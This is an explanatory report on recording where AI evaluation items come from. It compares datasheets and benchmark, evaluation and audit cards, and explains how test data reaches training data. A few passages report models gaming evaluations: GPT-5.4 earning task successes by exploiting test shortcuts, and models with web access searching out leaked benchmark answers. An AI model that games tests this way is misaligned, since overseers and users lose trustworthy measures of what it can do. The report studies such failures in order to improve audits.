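# Disclosing Where Evaluation Data Came From in AI Audits

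## Evaluation data and its place in an AI audit

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a set of questions or tasks, compares its answers with a standard, and reports the outcome, usually as a score. An audit is a formal assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that developed it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a report that other people rely on. AI audits rely largely on evaluations, and the result of an evaluation depends on which questions or tasks the evaluators use. For example, a system that answers nearly every textbook question correctly may fail on half of the questions its users ask. A provenance record is an account of where the test questions came from, who made them and when, and what anyone changed or removed before testing.

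The smallest unit of an evaluation is the test item. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it as an individual question or problem in an evaluation. An item can also be a prompt, a case or a longer task, and it often comes with a reference answer for marking the response. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that many developers use to compare their systems.

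People in the field often use auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points) interchangeably, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, and assessment as involving either or both. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation therefore produces a measurement, and an audit adds a judgement about what the measurement supports, so an auditor adds very little by repeating a developer's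 score without asking what went into it.

### Who makes the report and who relies on it

In a hypothetical case, a state agency puts a chatbot on its website to advise people on public benefits, such as help with food or rent. The developer is the company that built the chatbot, and the auditor is the outside firm that tests it and writes the report. A regulator may require the audit, or may use it to decide whether the agency and the developer have followed the law. The readers are everyone else with a decision to make, including the official deciding whether to keep the chatbot running, the charity that helps applicants, and the applicants themselves. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need reliable ways to check the promises made by developers of the most capable AI systems.

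The developer, the auditor and the reader of the report know very different amounts. The developer knows, or could find out, what the chatbot saw in training, and may hold the logs of real conversations. The auditor knows how it chose its own questions and whatever the developer agreed to share, while the reader has only the report. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about the leading systems rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information.

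NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, states in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations. Some people who sent NTIA comments doubted that audits would do even this, and warned of "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to misrepresent what a system does. Their doubt is still reasonable, since Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit, even as AI companies' leaders call for outside auditors.

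The benefits chatbot is invented, but similar systems are plausible. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (September 2026), Gounder described putting 37 questions to a chatbot that the US government offers to the public. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) studies how language models, the AI behind such chatbots, might help people navigate SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. Participants wanted to ask "very specific questions" about their own situation and get the regulations that applied to it. It is hard to test a chatbot on such questions because the right answer depends on details that a general question about the rules would leave out.

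### From a question to a score

Suppose a woman whose hours at work have just been cut asks a benefits chatbot whether her food aid will change if her brother, who earns cash from odd jobs, moves in with her. An evaluator may later take her question from the chatbot's logs and turn it into a test item. Another item may come from a test writer who thinks the test should cover the rules on shared households and makes up a question about them. Both items can end up in the same test, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell where either one came from.

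Items from real use come from particular people at a particular time. For example, the million conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, came from people who were given free access to two OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. Researchers at OpenAI used WildChat as a stand-in for their own private traffic and found that it predicted the rates of bad behaviour in real use to within a factor of about three, on average. That is accurate enough for some purposes and far too coarse for others, and readers can't judge which without knowing where the conversations came from. For the benefits chatbot, the dates matter as much as the people, because a question asked before a rule change may now have a different right answer. If an author or a language model wrote the items instead, readers would want to know which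 author or model it was and what instructions were used.

Evaluators then discard some of the data they have gathered. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about a well-known programming benchmark, each item comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source software projects. Human reviewers validated a subset of 500, and Epoch runs the 484 that work on its own equipment. Leaving out 16 items will seldom change a conclusion, but other filters change it a great deal. For one set of safety tests, OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. It warned in the published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". Without that warning, readers could easily have mistaken them for the rates that ordinary users encounter. An evaluator could also drop the items that a system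 tends to fail, and readers could not tell from the score alone.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a right answer. For the question about the brother, that might be an experienced caseworker, a lawyer, or another language model working from the agency's manual. Mistakes at this stage are common enough that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats "broken problems" as a standard risk. These are items with wrong reference answers, ambiguous wording or missing files, and they can persist in widely used tests. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI afterwards checked the tasks for flaws. Readers of an audit report do not know who set the answers, or whether anyone checked them, unless the auditor discloses it.

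Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a system until it performs well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to do this on one set of test items and report results from another, which they should not look at while making adjustments. It ranks failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether evaluators followed this advice, or whether the system had internet access during the test and could look up the answers.

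How answers are scored can change a result substantially. A person, a simple rule, or a second language model can mark the answers. If a model does the marking, evaluators should, according to the network's guide, compare a sample of its marks with human ones. The OpenAI playbook describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, an independent evaluator, on tasks of different lengths. The model initially seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. When METR disallowed those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, even though the tasks and the model's attempts at them were the same.

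The report comes last, and whoever writes it chooses which runs to include, which averages to print and how much to explain. A reader who sees a single figure can't tell how many runs came before it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs and labelling each one as coming from a debugging, development or final run. Even careful developers and outsiders leave gaps when they publish results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and six days later clarified which alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) it had constructed after training. The order matters because a developer can shape training, knowingly or not, around a test that already exists.

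Three problems can arise along this route. The first is contamination, a model's exposure to test items, or close variants of them, in training or during the test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave contamination as a main reason for recommending that a benchmark it had helped to create be abandoned. The second is cherry-picking, which means choosing items, tests, model versions or runs because they give a favourable result. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even rigorous evaluations offer little insight "if reported selectively or obscurely". The third is the difference between test and real use, which concerns external validity. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask whether the evaluation generalises across different environments or settings.

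Repeating runs or reporting more decimal places will not expose any of these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical programming benchmark whose scores barely change between runs. Its items came from a tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones trained on that site. The conclusion that these models can program is therefore false, even though the scores are reproducible. Readers also cannot count on developers to have checked for contamination. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers do not currently track or disclose it.

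### One score from three sources

The auditor of the benefits chatbot asks it 1,000 questions and marks 850 of the answers right. The report gives a score of 85%.

An official who reads only that would conclude that the chatbot gets roughly one answer in seven wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative, and the official might well decide that a chatbot with that error rate is better than an hour on hold. The figure also looks reliable, because by the usual formula a score of 85% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

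Suppose the auditor also reports where the questions came from. It took 400 from a public benchmark on benefits rules, had a language model write another 400, and drew 200 from logs of questions people had asked the chatbot.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Written by a language model | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| User logs | 200 | 110 | 55% |
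| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The chatbot gave wrong answers to 90 of the 200 questions that came from logs of real use, compared with 60 of the other 800. If the 200 are a random sample of the logs, the margin of error puts the chatbot's score on such questions between 48% and 62%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. An official who saw these results would probably not let the chatbot advise applicants unsupervised. Giving it to caseworkers instead would not clearly solve the problem, because its usefulness to them may also depend on its accuracy. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots could help caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

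The arithmetic also shows how much of the 85% was the auditor's own doing. The overall score is an average of the three separate scores, weighted by the share of questions from each source:

0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 85%

The chatbot does not determine those weights. Performing just as before, it would score about 74% on 500 questions from the logs and 250 from each of the other sources, and about 91% on 50 from the logs and 475 from each of the others. An auditor could defend any of these mixtures, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which one produced it.

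The breakdown has several possible explanations. The 95% may reflect knowledge of the rules, or the benchmark's questions may have been in the chatbot's training data. The language model may have written tidy questions that are easy for another language model to answer. The 55% may be too low if the auditor picked conversations that had ended in complaints, or if some of the reference answers were out of date. Each explanation calls for a different response from the agency. To choose among them, the official would need more of the provenance record: when the benchmark came out, when the chatbot's training ended, how the auditor selected the log questions, and who wrote the reference answers.

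Auditors have reasons to hold some of this back. Questions from logs can contain details of people's lives, and evaluators keep test questions private partly to keep them out of the training data of future models. But an auditor can disclose that 200 questions came from the logs of a given month, and how it chose them, without printing the questions. Current guidance does not clearly call for this disclosure. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The OpenAI playbook's list of disclosures includes evaluators' contamination checks and enough detail about the tasks for readers to understand which skills a test covers, but it has no separate entry for where the tasks came from. The benefits auditor could arguably satisfy that list by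 adding one sentence on the topics covered and one on contamination checks to the 85% figure.

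## What datasheets, evaluation cards and audit cards record

An auditor who wants to record where test items came from can start from existing forms. Researchers have published forms for documenting datasets, benchmarks and evaluations since 2018. Most of these researchers had another purpose, such as helping developers choose a benchmark, and few of the forms would give the official in charge of the benefits chatbot all the information missing from the 85% figure.

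### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that people who create a dataset should write a similar document for it. A datasheet is a structured set of questions about a dataset, with the creators' answers. It can describe data for training or data for testing, so a benchmark can have one. The questions fall into seven groups:

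- Motivation covers why the creators made the dataset, who they are and who funded them.
- Composition covers what the items are, how many there are, what larger set they come from and what errors they contain.
- Collection process covers how the creators obtained the items, over what period and with whose help.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling covers what the creators changed, removed or added afterwards.
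- Uses covers the tasks that suit the dataset and those that do not.
- Distribution covers who can get the dataset, when and under what licence.
- Maintenance covers who looks after the dataset and how they correct and update it.

Much of a provenance record would fit under the headings composition, collection and preprocessing. Under composition, creators state whether the dataset contains every possible item or only a sample. If it is a sample, they state what larger set it came from and how they checked that it represents that set. For the 200 log questions in the benefits audit, the larger set is the chatbot's logs. Statisticians call this the sampling frame, meaning the list or stream of cases the sample comes from.

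In the collection section, creators explain how they acquired each item, what sampling strategy they used, who collected the data and what those people earned. They also state when they collected the data and whether it was created in the same period. Collection and creation can be years apart, for example if an auditor copies an old question about food aid from an online forum.

The preprocessing questions explicitly cover removing items. Creators also state whether they kept the raw data and whether others can get the software that processed it. An auditor who answered these questions fully would have to say if they had dropped any test items, and anyone with the raw data could then see which ones. Gebru and colleagues worded all the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

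Datasheets have no question about contamination. Creators do give the date they first published the dataset, which a reader can compare with the date a model's training ended. Datasheets also have no specific question about items that a language model wrote, although creators could mention these when they explain how they acquired the data.

A datasheet is the dataset creators' own account, which a reader has to trust or check some other way. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking data provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains.

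Dataset creators tend to leave out how they collected and processed the data, which an auditor would want to know. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of public datasets and found that the sections on collection and processing were the least complete. Many datasets had no information on these stages. The section on uses was the most complete, followed by the one on motivation. The study covers public datasets in general, so the pattern may be weaker for benchmarks, whose creators often publish a paper as well.

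### Cards for benchmarks, results and audits

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard summary for benchmarks. The summary's data section has four fields, for source, size, format and annotation. The source field covers both where the items came from and how they were collected. The card for BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, gives the source as "Hand-crafted templates based on social biases". The card for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that may lead a model to produce toxic text, lists Reddit and a collection of web pages, but not the method used to choose the 100,000 prompts from them. The template has a field for quality checks but none for removed items or contamination.

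Sokol and colleagues also interviewed ten people who use benchmarks. One looked for recent data and a verifiable source. Another would not trust non-chemists to annotate a chemistry dataset. More than half wanted to see example items, which the card did not include. Adding examples seems sensible for audits too, because the official could learn a good deal about what the benefits auditor tested from one invented but typical question per source, with very little extra work for the auditor.

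*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, is closer to what an auditor needs. It contains 27 questions under five headings: context, scope, structure, method and alignment (whether the evaluation is reliable and valid). It lists seven types of source for test inputs, including existing datasets, experts, crowdworkers, synthetic data and data from real use. It also lists sources for the reference answers, including another model. The benefits auditor could record in a single line the mix of benchmark questions, machine-written questions and questions from logs.

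The completed examples show how little a "source" entry may contain. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the entry is "Curated dataset (publicly available)". For HumanEval, a programming test from OpenAI, it is "New dataset (released with eval)". Neither entry gives the origin of the items. The HumanEval sheet records that experienced programmers wrote the problems by hand, but under quality and reliability, where a reader might not look for it. It lists contamination under known limitations, with a warning that models could have seen HumanEval's test cases because they are public. Such a warning identifies a risk but doesn't show whether anyone checked a particular model for it.

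In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card that summarises one model's results. The card lists input and output types, languages, each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method, safety tests, and any external risk assessments. It has no field for where the benchmark items came from. Dhar and colleagues suggest linking each benchmark to a separate document, such as a BenchmarkCard.

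This division of labour works reasonably well for a famous benchmark, because many developers use the same items and can share one description, but it works less well for an audit. The benefits auditor made or collected 600 of the 1,000 questions for this one test, so there is no existing card to link to. The auditor would have to write one, and the EvalCards template would not prompt them to do so.

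Audit cards record the circumstances of an audit. *Audit Cards* proposes that auditors report six features: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (including how they were selected and paid), and who reviewed the work. They should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, including any constraints on data sampling. For details of method, the paper refers auditors to the specialist literature on each kind of test, so how much else they report about the test items depends on which other guidance they use.

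### Evaluation Cards and the meaning of "provenance"

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach from the similarly named EvalCards. Its software assembles records from existing material, so nobody has to fill in a new form. It combines automatically written benchmark cards, a shared repository of evaluation results called Every Eval Ever, and public catalogues of models. By June 4, 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations.

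The software places each score on a path with up to five levels: family (a group of related benchmarks), composite (a named collection that presents several benchmarks together), benchmark, split (a subset of the benchmark's items) and metric (the scoring rule). A benchmark need not belong to a composite. For example, someone might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. Ghosh and colleagues' records place this score under the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis composite, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-math split and the accuracy metric. A reader can then see whether two scores labelled "MATH" concern the same questions. The benefits auditor could use the split level to report 95%, 90% and 55% for the three sources of questions instead of a single 85%.

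Four signals accompany the scores. The reproducibility signal flags missing settings that someone would need to rerun the test. For most tests, these are the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and the maximum answer length. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also include the evaluation plan and its limits. The completeness signal is the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in for a given benchmark. The comparability signal flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations.

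The remaining signal, called "provenance", mainly records who published the result, whether the model's developer, an outsider, or both working together. It also lists risks that another program has attached to the benchmark. All the policy specialists whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed wanted to know who had reported a result, which is reasonable because developers benefit from high scores. But who reported a result has little to do with where the test items came from. An outsider's results get the same label whether the questions came from an internet forum or from caseworkers, and results on identical questions get different labels if a developer ran one test and an outsider ran the other. The label also depends on how evaluators describe their own relationship with the developer.

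Other parts of the records contain some information about where items came from. Each benchmark card has a free-text field for data origins, collection methods and preprocessing, and another for annotation. Each result includes the dataset's name and usually its location. In one published example, the company Writer tested the model Kimi-K2-Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and reported a score of about 84%. The result lists a different online repository for the questions from the one on the benchmark's card. An auditor could use this information to check whether the copy matches the original, but not to find out who wrote the questions or which models had already been exposed to them.

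Contamination has no structured field. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 52 papers to develop a framework for what a good evaluation report should contain, and they included contamination in it. But their software has fields only for items that evaluators were likely to have published, so contamination appears only in free-text notes on limitations, which do not count towards completeness. A benchmark could therefore score 100% for completeness even if nobody had checked whether any model's training data contained its questions. Ghosh and colleagues recognise this gap and describe a field for contamination controls as the most consequential addition they could make in the near term.

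The table compares what each format has on test items.

| Format | How items were sourced | How items were generated | How items were filtered | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets, from Gebru and colleagues | Several questions, including dates and sampling | Covered by a general question on how creators acquired the data | Yes, including removed items | No question, but a publication date |
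| BenchmarkCards, from Sokol and colleagues | One field | In the same field | No field | No field |
| Eval Factsheets, from Bordes and colleagues | A list of source types | Synthetic data is one of the types | Only as a step in the test procedure | Under known limitations |
| EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Audit cards, from *Audit Cards* | Left mainly to other guidance | Left to other guidance | Left to other guidance | Left to other guidance |
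| Evaluation Cards, from Ghosh and colleagues | A free-text field and the dataset's location | In the same free-text field | In the same free-text field | Free-text notes on limitations |

Datasheets, the oldest of the three formats, still have the fullest questions on sampling and removal. An auditor choosing among the three would probably do best to start from a datasheet and add two questions, one on any language model that wrote items and one on checks for contamination.

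### How much developers and auditors disclose

*Audit Cards* also surveys 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside organisations. It scores each report 0, 1 or 2 on nine components (the six features plus justifications, assumptions and limitations), where 0 means no information and 2 means a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Integrity averaged only 0.15, and access and resources 0.35.

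Of the 20 reports, 3 gave any information on integrity and 7 gave any on access, and none earned more than one point for either. The three that covered integrity tended to describe contracts with people in the human comparison group, not the terms on which the auditors worked. Four documents from Google DeepMind had averages between 0.56 and 1.44, so reporting varied widely even within one company.

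*Audit Cards* measures how thoroughly people reported, not how well they tested. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would earn full marks for review. The scale is coarse, the sample is small, and every report in it is now well over a year old. The origin of test items was not one of the nine components, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 20 reports disclosed it.

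*Evaluation Cards* reports much larger and more recent numbers. Among 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed for reproducibility. Among 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second result for comparison. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported a comparable score, the scores differed by more than the threshold. For instance, the scores that three organisations reported for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

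Both a developer and an outsider had published results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' results contained 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and the outsiders' results contained 16.6%. Developers seem to disclose less, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Part of the collection comes from standard testing software, which can save its settings automatically, and outsiders may use such software more often. A developer who explained the settings in a technical report could also appear to have disclosed nothing if nobody had copied them into the repository.

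The median benchmark had entries in 3 of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching automatic card, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The low median therefore reflects how few benchmarks have a card at least as much as how little their creators published. Even if a benchmark's creators had written 40 pages on the origin of its questions, it would probably still score about 11% without a card.

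Neither survey directly measures how often evaluators disclose the source of their test items. The closest evidence is the study of dataset documentation, in which the sections on collection and processing were the least complete. Evaluators who leave out a setting as simple as temperature are probably not much more careful about recording the history of their questions.

### Who fills in the forms

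The usual objection to all these formats is that they take time and people don't complete them. Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets will always burden the people who write them, and may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. When they tested their questions with product teams, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the others. *Audit Cards* concedes that thorough reporting could take time that small auditing organisations need for the audit itself.

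Scale is a further difficulty. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *MetaGAI* (2026) that community platforms such as Hugging Face now host more than two million models and datasets, and that many of their developers lack the capacity to document them properly. People who do fill in a form may do it carelessly. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues cite a finding in *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) that only 14% of AI model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those mentions were identical.

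The objection is weaker for audits than for volunteers' datasets. Someone usually pays an auditor to write a report, and the auditor has to choose the questions anyway. Noting the reasons for those choices at the time takes minutes, but working them out a year later could take days.

Supporters of the cards also reply that software can fill them in. Hofmann and colleagues built a system that does this for benchmarks. It collects information about a benchmark from a software catalogue, its Hugging Face page and its research paper, and a language model then writes the card. Next, the system splits the card into small factual statements, searches the collected material for evidence, and scores each statement from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the sources support the statement, near 0 that they contradict it, and around 0.5 that they do not settle the matter. The system flags low-scoring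 statements for a language model or a person to correct. Ghosh and colleagues use cards from this system in *Evaluation Cards*.

Sokol and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to draft 100 such cards from published papers, and asked the benchmarks' creators to check them. Of the 25 who replied, 10 found everything correct or asked only for minor changes. Some of the suggested corrections concerned where the data came from and whether people or models had annotated it, which are central to a provenance record. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

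Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models on a similar task. They collected 2,541 sets of documents, each containing a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. For each set, they built a reference card from all three documents and then asked models to write the card from the paper alone. The models faced a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. While building the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues found that drafts by different models agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, mostly because the sources said little about them. Agreement between automatic drafts is therefore poor evidence that a card is informative. Models and datasets with three matching documents are likely to be better documented than most, so the task may be harder for others.

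Better models will fix some of these problems, but no model can recover a fact that nobody wrote down. If the benefits auditor discards 60 questions without mentioning it, a program that reads the published report cannot detect this. It also cannot recover the instructions that the auditor gave to a language model, or the month that the logs came from, if these are unreported.

A card can also mislead readers when every statement in it is true. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that is mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions that deal with Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese as the language would pass their factual check. Similarly, a card for the benefits audit could correctly state that the test "includes questions from real users" but omit that these questions made up only a fifth of the test and that the chatbot got 45% of them wrong.

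Gebru and colleagues oppose automation for a different reason. They want creators to fill in datasheets by hand because the questions may lead them to notice a problem and change what they are doing. An auditor who has to describe the sampling frame before collecting any questions might realise that the plan covers only conversations that ended in complaints. Software that reads the finished report runs too late to prompt a change in the plan. A reasonable compromise would be for software to fill in the benchmark's name, size, licence and metrics, and for the auditor to write the entries on sourcing, filtering and contamination.

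### A provenance record for the benefits chatbot

A useful record can be short, like the invented example below, which describes the 1,000 questions in the benefits audit. The chatbot's training ended in January 2026, and the auditor tested it in September 2026.

| | Public benchmark | Written by a language model | User logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Author and date | A university legal clinic, March 2025 | A named model from another developer, August 2026, with its instructions attached | Members of the public, June 2026 |
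| Sampling frame | The benchmark's 1,600 questions | None: the model wrote questions from the agency's manual | All 9,400 questions from June 2026 |
| Selection | Random, after removals | Every draft that passed the checks | Random draw of 260, before removals |
| Removed before testing | 80 on programmes that the state does not run | 120 of 520 drafts: 70 near-duplicates and 50 that a caseworker found unclear | 60 of 260: 45 without the facts needed for an answer and 15 with personal details that the auditor could not remove |
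| Reference answers | The clinic, March 2025 | The same model, with a caseworker checking 100 of the 400 | Two caseworkers, using the rules in force in September 2026 |
| Possible contamination | Public for ten months before training ended; the developer has not searched its training data | Written after training ended | The developer states that it did not train on the logs; the auditor has not checked |

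A datasheet could record nearly all of this. An Eval Factsheet could include the three types of source and a note on contamination, and an EvalCard for the chatbot could include the topic, the metric and the 85% figure.

With the record, the official can set aside some explanations for the chatbot's scores. The auditor drew the log questions at random, so the 55% does not reflect a deliberate choice of difficult conversations. Outdated reference answers are also an unlikely cause, since the caseworkers used current rules. The 95% on the public benchmark is still hard to interpret because contamination is possible.

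The entry on questions removed from the logs may be the most useful to the official. The auditor dropped 45 of the 260 questions, or about 17%, because nobody could answer them without more facts. Dropping them is defensible, since a question without a right answer is hard to mark. But people will keep asking the chatbot such questions, and a good caseworker would respond by asking for the missing details. The audit did not test whether the chatbot does this or guesses, so the agency would need a separate test before relying on the chatbot.

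## What a provenance record reveals about contamination

The benefits chatbot's 95% score on the public benchmark is hard to interpret because the questions may have been in the chatbot's training data. A provenance record helps a reader judge how likely this is, but it is more informative about some kinds of exposure than others.

### How test questions reach a model

Contamination is most direct when the training data contains a verbatim copy of the test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this can happen. Developers gather training data from websites where researchers have posted their tests. Some tests reuse text that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Evaluators also send questions to a developer's servers to run a test, and the developer may store them and train a later model on them.

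The creation date is the most useful entry, because a question written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. For older questions, the publication history shows whether they were online before training ended, and whether the answers were too. A thorough record would also list the companies whose systems had already been tested on the questions, since each may have kept a copy.

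Some test creators add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the test from their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test. It may have been trained on the questions even if it can't, because copies of them may lack the string, and the web pages that the questions came from never contained it.

A model can also learn from a reworded or translated version of a question. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training dataset translated into 36 languages, warns that simple text matching can miss translated test items that still raise scores. The dataset's creators removed test material from the English documents for one experiment, but not from the dataset they released. A developer who uses that dataset could unknowingly train on translated test questions, and the record for the original test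 would not reveal this. The legal clinic wrote its benefits questions in March 2025, but advice websites have probably been answering differently worded versions of many of them for years.

Developers can also use a published test to generate similar questions and train on them. The AAIMES Network's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives this as a reason to withhold a large part of any test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, online discussions and material produced by other models may remain in the training data after a developer has deleted the original questions. A provenance record can show that a developer had the opportunity to generate similar questions, because the test was public or the developer held a copy, but not whether anyone did so.

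Finally, a system with web access can look up the answers during the test. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* recounts how Anthropic's engineers found answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, in academic papers and on code-sharing sites. The model could sometimes find a leaked answer with its first search. According to Samsen Knowledge, this affected only 9 of the 1,266 problems, but the number could grow as more people write about a test. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a programming benchmark, reports that models that recognise a benchmark often look for an existing solution. On 50 tasks, it saw signs of this recognition in 49% of trials with Claude Fable 5 and 16.7% with the older Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor should therefore record whether the system had web access and which sites were off limits.

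| Route | Entries that point to it | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Creation date, publication history, earlier tests of the developer's systems, canary string | Whether the developer removed the copy before training |
| Paraphrase or translation | Creation date, original source of the material | Whether other versions exist, and where |
| Training data generated from the test | Publication history, who held the items | Whether anyone generated such data |
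| Lookup during the test | Web access, blocked sites | Whether the system found an answer, unless the auditor kept logs |

Most of these entries show only that the model could have trained on the questions. To find out whether it did, someone has to examine the training data, which usually only the developer holds. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues trace this problem to a change in who chooses the training data. Evaluation designers used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now developers choose their own training data, often without releasing it, and other people write the tests.

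Dates can rule out training on specific test items, though they can't prove it happened. The benefits auditor drew its log questions from June 2026, five months after the chatbot's training ended, so those exact conversations cannot have been in the training data unless the developer has updated the model since. The dates are better evidence than the developer's unchecked statement that it did not train on the logs. They don't rule out training on earlier logs, in which other applicants may have asked similar questions.

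### Measuring overlap with n-grams

Developers who search their training data for benchmark questions usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, sets out a typical procedure. The procedure converts the benchmark questions to lower case, removes very common words and splits the rest into runs of 13. It discards runs that come from standard exam instructions and runs that also appear in the part of a benchmark intended for training. Then it scans the dataset for the remaining runs and reports the overlap.

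The question "Will my food aid change if my brother moves in with me and earns cash from odd jobs?" has 18 words, so it contains six runs of 13 words if common words are kept. A web page that quotes the whole question matches all six. Changing "brother" to "sister" presumably leaves the right answer the same, but a page with that change matches none of the runs because all six include the changed word. Runs of eight words would still produce three matches, but shorter runs also produce more false alarms.

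Long runs of matching words can also mislead. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found a 14-word match between a public training dataset and the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The match was a stock phrase that introduces a question, so it suggests that the dataset contained LSAT questions, but not necessarily the ones used in the test.

Once researchers have found the overlapping questions, they can score the model again without them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a study that did this. The researchers also deleted every row of training data that shared a 13-word run with any of 12 benchmarks, about 0.13% of 630 million rows, and trained a model from scratch on a selection of the remaining rows. This let them rule out verbatim overlap as the explanation for their main result. An auditor would need access to the training data to use either method.

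### How many developers report overlap

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues propose that developers who publish results on a public test should also publish either their training data or the amount of overlap between that data and the test, along with how they measured it. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals. They examined the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024, and found that 9 met this minimum. Four had released their training data, and the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis or described how they filtered their data. Three of the nine made new disclosures after the researchers contacted them, which suggests that asking developers to disclose helps.

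The survey set a low bar because it did not judge how good each developer's method was, and an overlap figure is useful only if the method behind it can detect the overlap. OpenAI passed for GPT-4, but it had also reported strong results for the model on programming-contest problems and claimed that there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that GPT-4 solved all of a set of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

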